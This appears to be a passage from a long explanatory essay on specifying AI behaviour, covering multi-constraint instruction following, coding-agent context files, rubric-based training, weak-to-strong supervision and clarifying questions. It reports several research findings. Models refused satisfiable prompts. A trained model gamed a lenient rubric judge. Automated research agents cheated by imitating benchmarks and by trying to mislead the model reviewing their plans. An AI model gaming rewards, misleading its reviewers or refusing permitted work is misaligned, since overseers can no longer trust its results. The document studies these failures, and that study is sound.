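In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints drawn from 36 types, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, including certain words or avoiding a letter. She used programs to reject combinations that no text could satisfy and to check every answer.

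The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints at least half the time until there were seven of them. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

Across all the models, the average success rate for an individual constraint in a prompt with *k* constraints was close to

$$72.0\%\times0.922^{k-1}.$$

Each extra constraint cut the rate by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, the models met about 41% of them on average but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts.

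### Whether the failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the joint success rate is roughly the product of the individual rates. Her pooled figures don't fit this well. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives 0.08%, but the observed rate is 5.7%, about seventy times higher.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 12.1%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The observed rate is still nearly four times as high.

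The rest must come from differences within each model's results. When given six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them on average. If its successes on the constraints were independent, it would have met all six about 40% of the time, but it did so at least half the time.

A likely reason is that some prompts are much easier than others. Across all the tests, avoiding a particular word succeeded 90% of the time, while writing a sentence that correctly gives its own word count succeeded 13% of the time. Suppose a model meets each constraint 90% of the time in half of the prompts and 50% of the time in the other half. Its average is 70%, which would predict that it meets all eight constraints in about 6% of prompts (0.7<sup>8</sup>). But it would meet all eight in about 22%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

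Some constraints also fail together. If a model writes the wrong number of sentences, it fails every constraint that depends on that number. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to write anything for about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most constraints at once. Vasileva found an average correlation of only 0.067 between pairs of constraints. Even so, a correlation of that size between all eight would raise the 0.08% to about 0.5% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes.

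Multiplying average rates therefore usually gives an estimate that is too low. The manager can use that estimate as a warning, but she needs to measure how often whole replies are right. If her assistant's failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request, she may be able to identify those requests and send them to staff.

### Longer lists of simpler rules

Newer models can follow much longer lists when the rules are simple. Eliav, whose comparison of prompt formats came up earlier, asked for short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules stayed the same throughout, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. These are the shares of essays that followed every rule, pooled across formats:

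| Number of rules | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 if its reliability per rule had stayed constant | 93.8% | 88% | 77% | 60% |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. Sonnet 5's actual results fell much faster, so the model must have become less reliable on individual rules as the list grew. This happened even though the longer lists had a larger share of word rules, which were easier than the five fixed rules.

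Instruction counts from different studies are hard to compare because almost anything can count as an instruction. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes IFScale (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), a test that asked 20 models to write a business report including between 10 and 500 given words. With 500 words, even the best models included only 68% of them. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. Most errors were omissions, and with 150 to 200 words to include, models were noticeably more likely to miss those late in the list.

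Kutomanov tried to define a comparable unit for counting requirements. Each of his rules replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules don't interact and a program can determine the right answer at every position. GPT-4o mini, a fairly weak model, could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. Its limit therefore depended on both the number of rules and how often it had to apply them.

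In Vasileva's tests, compliance with constraints on structure and order deteriorated twice as fast as compliance with constraints on words. It tended to deteriorate fastest for constraints that models often nearly met, such as staying within a word-count range. A manager's ban on naming competitors should therefore hold up better in a long prompt than an instruction to keep every reply between 55 and 60 words.

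### Requirements that conflict

Most of these tests exclude combinations of instructions that can't all be followed at once. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, left them in because people who write prompts don't check for them. They drew between 1 and 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22 and gave them to three models. With one instruction, all three models followed it about 96% of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

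These figures are low partly because some of the instructions contradict each other. Of the 231 pairs of instructions, 15 are contradictory, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150. A prompt with 20 of the 22 instructions contains about twelve contradictory pairs on average. Checking the pairs shows that even a perfect response could usually follow only 16 or 17 of the 20. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore closer to the best possible result than 60% suggests, but GPT-5-mini was still very far from it.

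Following one instruction can make a model break several others. GPT-5-mini once received eight instructions and followed the one that asked for valid JSON, a rigid data format for programs. As a result, it left out the closing summary line, short title and section of assumptions that other instructions required, and it did not write entirely in lower case as instructed. The JSON was valid, so no program raised an error.

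Other pairs were compatible but still failed when combined. Anand and Chattaraj put these at about 12% of the compatible pairs for Sonnet 4.6, though their reported confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes that estimate. Conflicts can't fully explain the decline, since GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models but the steepest decline.

The manager can resolve the conflict over the late £300 lamp by adding "check the date before the price". But she has to notice the conflict first, and the fix gives the model one more rule to follow.

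### How much newer models improve

Successive models from the same company have improved quickly on Vasileva's test. GPT-5.2 fell below half at two constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro at three and GPT-5.5 at seven. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell below half at two, Opus 4.6 at three and Opus 4.7 at six.

Some of this progress may have causes other than a better ability to handle many constraints. GPT-5.5 refused less often than its predecessors. Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, because it had been using up the lower limit on reasoning.

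None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which appeared in September 2026. These models may well handle ten or more of Vasileva's constraints. But by the same arithmetic, any model that is slightly unreliable on each requirement will often break at least one if the list is long enough.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Long prompts have had disappointing results in one everyday use, the instruction files that programmers keep for coding agents (often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md).

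*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested whether context files help coding agents. It used model-written files on established programming tasks and developer-written files on new tasks from those developers' projects. Neither kind of file generally raised the success rate, and including them increased the cost of running the agents by over 20% on average. Overviews of the project's structure, which are popular in these files, didn't help.

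The agents mostly followed the instructions. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) reports that Gloaguen's agents explored more of the project, opened more files and ran more tests. It describes the result as a general reduction in success, which is a stronger claim than Gloaguen's own summary that the instruction files brought no general improvement.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with Claude Code and Codex on 17 real tasks from three projects. Over 288 runs, different ways of supplying context files had no measurable effect on whether the code was correct. The test could rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points, but could have missed smaller ones. Khatri examined the failures and found that the agents had designed a feature badly or connected its parts wrongly, and were not missing facts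 about the project that a file could have supplied.

A refund assistant could have the same problem. If the prompt requires it to open the courier's log for every request, it may do so even when the customer's message already includes the delivery date. The shop then pays for extra steps that don't improve the decisions.

The files can still be useful despite these results, because testing whether code works is a poor way to check whether it follows a team's naming conventions. Gloaguen concludes that the files are useful for specifying unusual coding practices. This fits what Yang and colleagues found, since a model can't guess a project's own conventions. By the same reasoning, the refund prompt probably doesn't need a paragraph on what online shops do.

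### Whether artificial tests exaggerate the problem

Much of the evidence comes from requirements that no customer would ask for, such as Vasileva's requirements that sentences get steadily longer or mirror each other. Even with only one constraint in the prompt, her models met it about 71% of the time. She calls twelve constraints a stress test and says that real systems typically combine two to six high-level constraints, plus unwritten norms.

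Real policies also differ in structure from Vasileva's prompts, where every constraint applies to every answer. Most of the manager's forty rules are irrelevant to any particular request. If three of them apply and the assistant follows each 98% of the time, it gets all three right about 94% of the time. The manager would do even better if a program put only the relevant rules in the prompt, but she would then depend on the program to find the right ones.

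Problems still appear in tests with more realistic requirements. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Purpura, Wang and colleagues at the bank Capital One asked five models to write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts that had to meet up to 20 requirements, such as short paragraphs, a consistent tone and a reason for every claim. Compliance varied considerably with the type and number of requirements and their position in the list.

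Kutomanov describes two other realistic tests, with very different results. AgentIF uses instructions from actual agent applications, including conditional rules and tool descriptions. Even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. In AdvancedIF, experts wrote the conversations and gave each up to 20 criteria. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of the conversations. The manager can't tell from these figures which result her own prompt would resemble.

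The objection therefore seems right about the exact limits, and she shouldn't apply a figure such as seven constraints for GPT-5.5 to a refund policy. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the decline, because compliance also varied with the number of requirements in Capital One's ordinary business writing.

Extra requirements can also affect the main task. Kutomanov reports that Mittal (2026) found that one model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a rule about the form of its answer. But Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found that models' code passed its tests at a fairly stable rate as the number of style rules rose to six. The manager should therefore check whether a new rule about the wording of replies changes any refund decisions.

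### Choosing and rewriting the requirements

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the dilemma by stating only the requirements that a model needs to be told. They started with prompts of 19 requirements and used Llama-3.3-70B, which follows instructions less well than GPT-4o. Two ordinary prompt optimisers gave inconsistent results, with small gains on two of the tasks and a loss of about one point on travel advice.

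The researchers then gave one of these optimisers a more informative score, the average success rate over all 20 requirements, whether or not the prompt stated them. The optimiser reordered the list, merged related items and sometimes dropped one. This raised the average success rate by 5.8 points.

They also built an optimiser that chooses which requirements to include in the prompt. Twenty requirements allow over a million combinations, so the optimiser uses the results of early trials to choose which to try next. It raised the average by 3.8 points and made the prompts 41% to 45% shorter. It removed about 53% of requirements overall, but 77% of the formatting requirements, which models tended to meet anyway.

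Together the two methods gained 4.8 points on average, but on travel advice each gained less than one point. Both methods also need a complete list of requirements and a way to check each one, so if the manager has never thought about gift cards, neither optimiser will add a rule about them.

Anand and Chattaraj tested a remedy that takes less work, in which a language model rewrote the list once, grouping and merging the instructions and adding a note about which take priority when they conflict. For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's rate by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet 4.6. They compared the rewritten prompt only with the unedited list and mechanical variations of it, so a careful person might have done just as well by hand.

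Repeating the requirements at the end of the prompt is simpler still. Kutomanov reports that this restored joint compliance to 90–100% in many of Mittal's tests.

### Splitting, checking and retrying

Splitting a task across several calls seems promising because models follow single requirements well. For a refund request, one call could decide which rules apply, another could make the decision, and a third could write the reply. If a separate call handled each of twenty requirements and met it 98.7% of the time, all twenty would be met about 77% of the time, assuming failures were independent. That is much better than 5%, but nearly a quarter of cases would still contain an error.

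Yang and colleagues suggest distributing requirements between parts of a system, but they didn't test this. It should work better for decisions than for a single piece of text. If one call adds the reason for a refusal and a later call shortens the reply, the reason may disappear.

Some requirements don't need a language model. An ordinary program can count the days since delivery and compare the price with £200, and will do so correctly every time if the dates and prices are right. Software can also force an output into a fixed format. The manager could then reserve the prompt for judgements that are hard to program, such as whether a complaint describes a fault.

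Checking the output afterwards could help a lot in principle. Suppose that the assistant meets each of twenty requirements 95% of the time, and a checker finds and repairs nine out of ten failures. Each requirement then holds 99.5% of the time, and all twenty hold about 90% of the time instead of 36%. (The checker's performance is invented.)

Vasileva found more modest gains when she asked three models to review and correct their own answers. GPT-5.5's joint success rose by 3.7 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 11.5, while Claude Opus 4.7 didn't improve. Asking models to plan before writing didn't consistently improve results.

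Retrying was limited by repeated mistakes. If a model has a success rate of *p* and its attempts are independent, at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If attempts were independent, five attempts at a 40% success rate would produce at least one success 92% of the time. Vasileva tried this with three other models and got only about two-fifths of the predicted gain, because a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. Five attempts still helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose success rate fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

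Her retries counted as a success if any of the five answers passed the programs' checks. The shop can use retries this way only if something can identify the correct answer. A program can verify a word count, but the manager might need another model to judge whether a refusal is considerate.

A model used as a judge can be much too lenient. Harada and colleagues gave models ten compatible instructions and used a program to check the responses, 21.3% of which followed all ten. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead, the figure was 65.7%. The validators that Yang and colleagues built did much better, but they judged one requirement at a time, and people had checked a sample of the validators' verdicts against their own judgments.

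### The work that remains

Yang and colleagues recommend that developers keep a full list of requirements separate from the prompt and include in the prompt only those the current model needs to be told. They also recommend testing every requirement regularly, including those the prompt omits, and choosing again which ones to include when the model changes.

This would keep the manager's prompt short, but she would still have to discover the requirements, write a check for each one and confirm that the checks agree with her own judgement. As with training examples, she would also have to find or invent cases where the rarely used rules apply, because a random sample of requests would contain too few such cases.

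That supports part of the claim by Li and colleagues that complex behaviour takes more prompt engineering. Better models can infer ordinary requirements, which shortens the prompt, and a program can search for good wording for the rest. The work of finding and testing requirements still grows with their number, and it can grow faster if combinations of rules also need testing.

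## When examples are scarce or no one can judge the answer

If forty rules are too many for a prompt, the manager could train the assistant on examples instead. But examples are also harder to supply when the task is more complex. Her archive may lack rare combinations of conditions, an expert may need hours to produce one example, and for some tasks, nobody may be able to tell which of two answers is better.

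### Rare combinations

Suppose a refund decision depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the item is faulty, whether the request is late and whether the customer paid with a gift card. These conditions can combine in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways. Even if every combination were equally common, the manager would need about 7,700 random requests on average to see them all.

In practice, some combinations are much rarer than others. If a kind of case makes up a share *q* of all requests, the probability that *n* random requests include at least one is

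$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a case arises once in 1,000 requests, the manager would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and labelling them at a minute each would take her 50 hours. For a 95% chance of seeing at least ten such cases, she would need about 15,700 requests.

Rare combinations can also be numerous. Suppose each of the ten conditions holds in 10% of requests, independently of the others. Exactly three conditions hold in 120 of the combinations, and each of those arises about once in 2,090 requests. An archive of two thousand requests would have no example of about 46 of these combinations.

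The manager can do much better by inventing cases. Six carefully chosen cases are enough to include every pair of conditions in all four combinations (both hold, neither holds, only the first holds, or only the second holds). Six examples are too few to train a model, but they show how much less there is to cover if conditions interact only in pairs.

A good objection to counting combinations at all is that a pretrained model doesn't need to see every one. If it has learned to refuse late requests, it can refuse a late request for a green lamp bought with a gift card, even if no training example matches. LIMA needed only 1,000 examples to learn to answer a wide range of questions in the right style.

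The objection holds when the right answer follows from common sense or from rules the model has learned, but not when the shop has made an exception. Suppose the shop gives store credit for faulty sale items bought with a gift card, because of how its accounting software works. A model won't learn this from separate examples about faults, sales and gift cards. In the shipping-charter experiments by Baines and colleagues, models followed the two clauses without demonstrations at most 53% of the time, even after training on documents that described them. The manager's work therefore depends mostly on the number of exceptions in her policy, which is usually far below 1,024.

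### Experts and rubrics

A refund decision takes a minute to label, but a lawyer might need three hours to write a good reply to a customer who says her kettle burned her hand and asks for compensation. Two thousand such demonstrations would take 6,000 hours and cost $900,000 at $150 an hour.

The lawyer could instead write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for grading a reply. A language model judge checks the reply against each criterion, and reinforcement learning uses the total score as the reward. Unlike a demonstration, which shows the model one good reply, a rubric can score thousands of attempts.

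Rubrics can involve a lot of expert work. HealthBench (2025) tests how well models handle conversations about health, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric, and together the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. The survey also warns against relying on the average score. Leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

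In the usual formula, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the judge finds that a reply meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault. The reward is

$$R=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_is_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}\right),$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the lawyer gives five points for telling the customer to stop using the kettle, three for explaining how to claim, two for contact details and two for an apology. A reply with only the warning scores 5/12, or 0.42. One with everything except the warning scores 0.58, so training would favour it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted checklists, since a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to score a group of criteria as a single item that counts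 only if all of them are met.

### Better scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested what happens when a model trains against rubrics for a long time. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with machine-generated rubrics, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' verdicts.

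With the weak judge, the model increasingly gained points it hadn't earned. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the medical criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The whole panel rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. The judge often gave credit for half of a two-part criterion, or for something an answer only implied. With the stronger judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21%, and the share didn't rise over time.

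The other problem lay in the rubrics themselves, and a better judge didn't solve it. The panel compared answers from the original model with answers from the model after medical training with the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

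The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. A writer can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they did not test whether rebalancing the weights would help. The judges were also all models, and might share a bias toward shorter answers. Still, the lawyer should probably give some weight to faults, such as promising compensation that the shop doesn't owe.

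Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without consulting the panel, when to stop training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. The difference in probability shrank as the model learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, roughly when the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's scores kept rising.

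Researchers have proposed several other remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that this leaves the rubric's defects in place, and repairs them before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise criteria during training, while keeping the original requirements. Testing these remedies still requires a better measure of quality than the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger judge from a different model family, but acknowledges that the judge's verdicts are not ground truth.

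### Labellers who take shortcuts

Human judges can also reward the wrong thing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 on people's choices among four pieces of text. For style, 5,000 choices were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the researchers asked for happier text, and 86% of the time when they asked for more vivid text. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement over 5,000.

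In summarisation, by contrast, the model mostly copied. After training on 60,000 choices by labellers, it took 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts directly from the posts, and 98% of those in its summaries of news articles from the articles. Yet labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, by 96% to 4% for the posts and 84% to 16% for the articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries.

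Copying did improve accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, so copying was an easy way for the model to be accurate.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labellers preferred copied sentences to good summaries written by people because they looked mainly for copying, which is a much faster way to check accuracy than reading the whole text. They didn't prove this, but if they are right, another 60,000 choices from the same labellers would also have taught the model to copy.

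The labellers could presumably have judged the summaries properly with more time. The problem is harder when nobody available knows the right answer. If the manager asks whether a scorch mark on a kettle means it could start a fire, she can't tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one, however long she spends on it.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a model can learn from a supervisor who knows less than it does. Testing this with people would require tasks that people can't judge, and then nobody could score the results. The researchers, at OpenAI, therefore used a small model in place of the person:

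1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the well-supervised large one the flawed labels had closed:

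$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{accuracy with flawed labels}-\text{small model's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{small model's accuracy}}.$$

For example, the small model might get 60% of answers right, while the large model gets 75% right after training on the small model's flawed labels and 90% after training on correct ones. The large model trained on flawed labels has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. If it had simply copied the small model, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

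The large model can do better than its supervisor because it may already have learned the relevant concept in pretraining. The labels then only have to indicate which concept to apply, and they can do that even if many are wrong. But if the mistakes follow an easily learned pattern, the model may learn that pattern.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models across 22 language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewarded the stronger model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student.

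Results were much worse on the task that matters most for training assistants, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. There the large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles they recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when the two models were closer in strength. Training a chain of progressively larger models, each on the labels of the one before, helped with chess but not with predicting preferences.

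More training could also make the student worse. When the gap between the student and its supervisor was large, the student's accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, because the student had started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, ordinary training on flawed labels should lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly.

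They also list reasons why the real problem may be harder. People's mistakes may differ from a small model's, and a future model may be very good at predicting what people would say. GPT-4's pretraining data also included text by people who could do these tasks well, but such text may not exist for tasks that no one can do well.

Later work has confirmed some of these worries. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the plain method fails when the kind of data changes, often leaving the strong model worse than its weak supervisors. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models with weak supervision still generally trail those trained on correct labels, and proposes learning which weak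 labels to trust.

### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without the supervisor altogether. ("Elicitation" here means drawing an ability out of a model, not a specification out of a person.) Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together well, in the pretrained model's own estimation. It gives each labelled dataset *D* the score

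$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

The sum measures how easily the model can predict each label *y*<sub>*i*</sub> from all the other labelled examples. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as rating reply A above reply B and also B above A. α sets the balance between the two parts. Without *I*(*D*), giving every example the same label could score highly.

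Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and has the model predict its label from the ones already there. It can also pick an old example again, which allows it to correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, it chooses the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
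4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced and compared the result with training on labels from outside:

| Task | Model's own labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
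| Is this claim true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The blog posts are the most interesting case because people are bad at this task. Five human judges got only about 60% right, so their labels would have been poor training data.

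Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from one of Anthropic's own reward models, so the comparison is only as reliable as that model.

The method can't discover a preference peculiar to one person. The researchers invented someone who always prefers poems that mention the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. It did no better than guessing. The same would happen with the manager's return period, since the labels would be consistent with one another whether the limit was 14, 21 or 30 days. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Searching for coherent labels amounts to favouring the answers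 to which the pretrained model already assigns the highest probability, which helps only if the right answer is among them.

### When the wrong concept fits better

The model may also find labels that fit together for the wrong reason. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy, and they built harder ones. They didn't test the full method by Wen and colleagues, but they tested a related method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also tested methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

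In one test, the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In another, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Another test used sequences of computer commands, a few of which were malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. A method trained on separate, easy examples did so 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with a smaller one. This is again the problem of rare cases, but here no one has labels to identify them.

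The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about maths, although the political questions have no agreed answer. Combining several methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues admit that some of their tests are unrealistic. Their most worrying point is that people would want these methods precisely when they have no correct answers to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed.

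### Whether models can design the data themselves

One reply is that models can now design and judge training data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner offered some of the best evidence for this in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set up agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open models, such as flattery, deception and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

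Five agents worked on each fault for up to two days. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, built the data, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on several benchmarks. It could then see what the others had tried and propose something better. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used answers the small model had written itself.

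The scoring avoided the weakness of weighted checklists by using the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53%, but a geometric mean of zero.

For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never been told about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours, and each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

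Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best dataset had about 2,400 examples, while developers of some open models have used between 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons for this stage of training. The model trained on those 2,400 examples scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten faults, and the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

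This supports the view that a capable pretrained model doesn't need an example of everything. But the early version already had some training on good behaviour, and Sonnet was optimising the same score that the researchers reported. Avoiding the ten faults is also a small part of what a company wants from an assistant. Narrow training data has caused broad misbehaviour in some cases, so it would be unwise to assume that the model's other behaviour stayed the same.

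People still did much of the specifying. They chose the faults and the benchmarks, and the choice mattered because methods optimised on a single benchmark didn't generalise. They also had to guard against cheating, which the researchers found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these were resubmissions of the same method for another chance at a higher score, but some involved training data built to imitate a benchmark, and others involved efforts to mislead the model that reviewed the plans.

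Chen and colleagues limit their claim to faults that somebody already knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks without a clear measure, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. At the shop, an agent could probably build good training data for refund decisions if the manager supplied a reliable test, but before it could do so for the scorched kettles, someone would have to work out which ones were dangerous.

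### The same limit for prompts

Prompts avoid some of these difficulties. The manager can state the exception for gift cards in one sentence without finding any examples of it, and a lawyer can write a page of advice faster than two thousand letters. But a prompt doesn't help the manager judge the answers. She can reword a question about whether a scorched kettle is safe as often as she likes and still not know which wording gives the most accurate answer.

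Burns and colleagues found that flawed labels also do harm in a prompt. Models did worse with five examples labelled by a weak supervisor than with five correctly labelled ones.

A prompt optimiser wouldn't solve this problem because, like reinforcement learning, it needs a score. The manager could pay an engineer to take some of the kettles apart and compare the findings with the assistant's answers. She would need those findings whether she had written a prompt or trained a model.

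## Having the model ask people what they want

Instead of writing a policy or labelling an archive, the manager could answer a model's questions about how she wants refunds handled.

This could save her effort because people often find it easier to judge a case than to foresee it. She might write for an hour without thinking of the blender that breaks on day 31, but she can probably decide what to do about it in seconds when asked. Questions can also target whatever is still uncertain. Her answer about one late request with a photo could show whether she follows the date rule or the photo rule, which her two thousand old decisions couldn't.

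### What a question is worth

*Expected information gain* measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. If θ is what the model wants to know, *q* a question and *y* an answer, it is

$$\text{EIG}(q)=H(\theta)-\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,H(\theta\mid q,y).$$

*H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and two bits is the uncertainty between four.

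Suppose the model considers four refund rules equally likely. The manager may require only an early date, only a photo, both, or at least one of the two. The table lists what she would decide under each rule.

| Case | Date only | Photo only | Both | Either | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, with photo | approve | approve | approve | approve | 0 bits |
| Day 10, no photo | approve | refuse | refuse | approve | 1 bit |
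| Day 40, with photo | refuse | approve | refuse | approve | 1 bit |

Asking her about the first case wastes her time. Either answer to the second rules out two of the four rules, and her answer to the third then identifies which of the remaining two is hers. If she answers wrongly 2% of the time, the second question gives 0.86 bits of information instead of 1.

Some uncertainty doesn't matter, though. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much better the result should be once the user has answered:

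$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big]-\max_y\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h].$$

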